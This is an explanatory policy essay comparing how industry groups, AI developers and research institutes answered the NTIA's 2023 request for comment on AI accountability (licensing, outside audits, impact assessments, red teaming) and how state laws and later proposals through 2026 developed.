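California and New York now require the largest AI developers to report incidents, but in 2023 the commenters disagreed about whether any new duties should be compulsory. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce was the least willing to accept new laws, while OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic supported compulsory licences, registration or testing for advanced models. BSA made the clearest proposal for duties that continue after release, but it opposed compulsory outside audits.

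### From existing law to licensing

The Chamber wanted companies to follow NIST's voluntary framework and agencies to enforce existing laws. It asked Congress to pass a national privacy law before any law on AI. For higher-risk uses, it said developers could supply a certificate explaining the standards they hold themselves to.

Existing law applies to systems in use. If the supermarket chain's hiring tool discriminates against women, employment law applies whether or not anyone tested the tool beforehand. But someone has to bring the case, and the *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023) from Data & Society, a non-profit research institute, argues that trade secrets and people's tendency to trust automated decisions make it difficult for a victim to prove harm in court. Victims may not even be able to find out how an algorithm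 affected them.

Google DeepMind's "hub-and-spoke" model also relied on existing regulators (the spokes), with NIST or a similar body as the hub. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, said regulators need to understand the differences between sectors, according to OnMSFT. Duties after release would vary by sector. A bank's supervisors can examine its models every year, while an employment regulator often acts only after someone complains. NIST could not remove these differences by itself, because it has no power to regulate.

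BSA, an industry group, wanted a new federal law requiring companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI systems to carry out impact assessments and have a risk management programme, with policies, processes and staff for finding and reducing risks. It argued that responsible companies would deal with AI risks without a law, but that "this will not be the case for all AI actors." This is a good argument against relying on voluntary frameworks. BSA also wanted the law to override state rules, so that companies would not face different duties for the same system.

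OpenAI proposed voluntary commitments for now, such as testing models before release, and licensing for future models. A developer might need a licence to create a model likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". To keep the licence, it might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security and deployment safeguards. OpenAI suggested that licensing the companies that supply computing power could help with enforcement.

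Microsoft's licensing proposal covered foundation models and the infrastructure they run on, Search Engine Journal reports. In the policy paper Goodman quotes, Microsoft proposed that developers notify the government of large training runs, assess dangerous capabilities, and have internal and outside experts test the model before release. For applications built on these models, Microsoft mostly wanted agencies to enforce existing law, according to Torres.

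Anthropic wanted the government to require outside red teaming before advanced systems are released. Companies would also have to disclose how they evaluated their models and what they found, though not necessarily to the public. Anthropic also proposed a confidential registry of large training runs, which would record details including the model's size, the safety plan and the procedures for halting the run.

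| Commenter | Main new duty it proposed or accepted | When the duty would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber | Instructions from developers to deployers | By the time of release |
| Google DeepMind | Left largely to sector regulators | Depends on the sector |
| BSA | Impact assessments and risk programmes for high-risk uses | Before release and every year afterwards |
| OpenAI | Licences for future, more capable models | Mostly before release |
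| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models | Development and deployment |
| Microsoft | Public registry of high-risk systems | While systems are in use |
| Anthropic | Registration of large training runs | Before training |
| Anthropic | Outside red teaming | Before release |
| Anthropic | Disclosure of evaluations | No stage specified |

A licence can affect an AI system after release if the regulator can attach continuing conditions to the licence or withdraw it. Microsoft's licensing proposal covered deployment, but OpenAI left most details of its proposal unspecified. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, warned in a comment cited by Goodman that waiting for permission could delay fixes to products already in use. A regulator could avoid this by exempting urgent fixes and reviewing them later. Others feared that licensing would protect large companies from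 new competitors.

### BSA's case against compulsory outside audits

BSA argued that AI auditing was too immature for the law to require it. Auditors had few common standards, so two of them could measure different things in the same hiring tool and reach different conclusions. The software firm could then hire the auditor whose criteria favoured it most.

This was a fair description of auditing in 2023. Goodman agrees that the lack of standards makes audits less useful, and notes that an international standard usually takes about three years to develop. But a company assessing itself can also choose favourable criteria, and outsiders may never see which ones it chose. BSA supported impact assessments by quoting a report, co-written by its member Workday, that called them practical because they "do not rely on technical standards".

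Auditors also have more benchmarks for hiring than for many other uses of AI. The four-fifths rule, for example, gives them a number to test against, although it would not settle every question about fairness. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that a standard for bias must specify how much difference between groups is acceptable, which is partly a value judgement.

BSA also objected that no professional body oversaw AI auditors or held them to ethical standards. Goodman reports that standards organisations were beginning to develop certification for auditors. ForHumanity, a charity that provides audit services, wanted certified auditors to be liable for falsely assuring the public that a system complied. Goodman warns that overly strict certification could reduce the supply of auditors, which was already too small.

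Both problems could be temporary, and BSA wanted NIST and industry to keep developing standards. But BSA said that even with a body to accredit outside auditors and standards for them to use, having to reveal trade secrets might deter companies from hiring them. Some audits would also require consumers' personal data, or access to the AI system itself, which could create a security risk.

How much an auditor needs to see depends on the audit's purpose. To check the hiring tool's pass rates, an auditor would need the supermarket chain's monthly totals and perhaps a sample of applications to confirm them, but not the software's code. BSA acknowledged that outside audits are common in cybersecurity, where auditors also handle sensitive information. Goodman mentions structured transparency, a technical approach that lets auditors get answers to specific questions without receiving all the underlying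 data.

### Confidential assessments and self-certification

BSA also wanted impact assessments to stay confidential. It argued that publishing them, or routinely sending them to regulators, would make companies less thorough. Companies could instead certify that they had done an assessment, and regulators could ask to see it during an investigation.

The concern about candour is plausible, because an employee who expects a competitor or a claimant's lawyer to read an assessment may leave out doubts managers need to know about. Goodman accepts that outside pressure could discourage rigorous self-examination, but adds that companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would.

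Under BSA's alternative, the public would learn very little. The software firm could assess the hiring tool at launch and again a year later, after women's pass rate had fallen, and truthfully issue the same certificate both times. A regulator could request the second assessment in an investigation, but would first need a reason to investigate.

Data & Society wanted the public to have access to assessments, citing the example of environmental impact statements, which US law requires agencies to publish and open to comment. It argued that without a commitment to publish from the start, a company may withhold assessments that make it look bad. One way to meet both concerns would be to publish a few required results and keep the internal discussion confidential, which is close to what New York City had already tried.

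### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The city's rules require the auditor to be independent, and the employer must post the results on its website, including each group's selection rate and how the rates compare.

BSA said other places should not copy the law, and gave three reasons. Independent audits raised the problems BSA had already described. The groups used in the calculations did not match those that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission uses to test for unequal impact. And publishing the results could discourage people from applying to companies with lower selection rates, making it harder to build a diverse workforce.

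BSA did not object to the yearly interval and proposed the same one for impact assessments. It accepted recurring review as long as the company did the review itself and could keep the results private.

The mismatch between the groups justifies amending the rules, but not giving up independent audits. The argument about discouraging applicants is stronger, because a woman who reads that a supermarket chain's tool passes women at 70% of the rate for men may well apply elsewhere. But she would be choosing with information that BSA's certificate would not give her, and the chain would have a reason to fix the tool before the next audit.

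### Auditors with more access, or less trust in auditors

Anthropic shared some of BSA's concerns but still wanted mandatory outside testing. It warned that audits could expose trade secrets and security weaknesses, and said that almost all red-teaming talent was inside private AI companies. It proposed building up good outside testing first, then making it a condition of release.

Anthropic wanted auditors of highly capable models to have more access than ordinary customers. A model that fails at a dangerous task may succeed after fine-tuning on examples of that task, so an auditor who cannot fine-tune the model may underestimate what it can do. But giving auditors the model's weights would increase the risk of theft. Anthropic was therefore building an interface that would let ARC, its outside evaluator, fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Auditors could also use such an interface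 to retest a model after release, although Anthropic proposed making red teaming compulsory only before release.

Anthropic's experience with ARC also revealed a problem with independence, because auditors still relied heavily on AI companies' staff, who knew best how to bring out a model's abilities. Anthropic suggested that companies and auditors temporarily exchange staff, but acknowledged that they would have to deal with conflicts of interest. To protect secrets, it suggested that auditors work under non-disclosure agreements and without direct contact with a system's developers, and that only general findings be made public. It also raised the possibility of companies certifying their own compliance, which is closer to BSA's position.

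OpenAI said that independent assessments could become more valuable as models improved, but that it was unclear how to select assessors and what they should measure. At the time, OpenAI chose its own outside testers.

Data & Society accepted that developers would always assess their own systems, but questioned whether they alone should choose the measures. It warned that even independent auditors might soften their findings to keep a good reputation with the industry. BSA had raised a similar concern, that companies could shop around for favourable auditors, and treated it as a reason not to require audits. Data & Society instead wanted to protect auditors' independence, for example by funding their work in other ways or pooling resources.

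The AI Now Institute, a research group, was more sceptical of audits. Goodman quotes a paper it published in August 2023 with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and EPIC. The three groups predicted that self-regulation would fail, and criticised rules that rely mainly on audits, especially those done by companies themselves or their contractors. They wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful, instead of relying on audits after release. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to this kind of approach in its own comment. According to its *Google comes out against a 'Department of A.I.'*, it complained of AI being treated as "guilty until proven innocent".

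Requiring proof before release would put the burden on the company that knows the product best. But it would not catch faults that appear later, as happened with the hiring tool.

### NTIA's answer

In March 2024, NTIA recommended independent evaluations of AI systems before release and "on an ongoing basis". These would be compulsory where federal agencies saw a need. Goodman also suggests that a federal body could periodically collect evidence that systems in use still perform as their makers claim.

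This went further than BSA wanted, but NTIA accepted part of BSA's argument. Goodman concedes that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not be feasible yet, and that some requirements might need to start later. She expects requirements to help the audit profession mature, whereas BSA wanted standards and professional oversight to come first. A delayed start date could give auditors time to prepare and companies a reason to hire them.

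The recommendation covered systems that could seriously harm people's rights or safety, so it could include the hiring tool. Alan Davidson, NTIA's head, gave narrower examples when he presented the report. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), he said the government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect physical safety or health.

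Some critics still preferred voluntary rules. In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said the US should encourage businesses to hire more AI developers and engineers instead of more auditors and lawyers.

NTIA's recommendation depended on other agencies, some of which would have needed new powers. NTIA's report also relied on work under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, including NIST's guidance on testing and evaluation. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, notes in *National Report Emphasizes Accountability in AI Applications* that his administration has taken a different direction on AI policy.

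### Illinois's audits and Anthropic's draft bill

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It applies to a small group of companies and takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits beginning in 2028. GovAI, a research centre, had asked NTIA in 2023 for similar outside audits of foundation model developers, before and after release. New York City's older law is more relevant to the hiring tool, because SB 315 is not aimed at companies like the supermarket chain.

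In October 2026, Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

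The draft bill appears less strict than Anthropic's 2023 comment in at least two respects. Anthropic wanted detailed access limited to "highly-vetted auditors", although vetting need not involve a government licence. It also wanted developers to halt deployment if a model exceeded a risk threshold without adequate safeguards, and regulators to review the model. Under the bill, the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. The bill would also override some state laws, as BSA had wanted in 2023. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

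OpenAI also shifted its position in March 2025, when it asked the Trump administration for a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the federal government, along with relief from state AI laws. In 2023 it had supported licensing for the models that such a partnership would cover.

Microsoft kept to its position for at least the first few months. Brad Smith, its president, told the Senate in September 2023 that legislation should promote accountability for both developing and deploying AI, and he repeated Microsoft's call for compulsory "safety brakes" in his written testimony (Smith, 2023). In another policy document, Microsoft supported internationally coordinated licensing for developing and deploying the most capable models.
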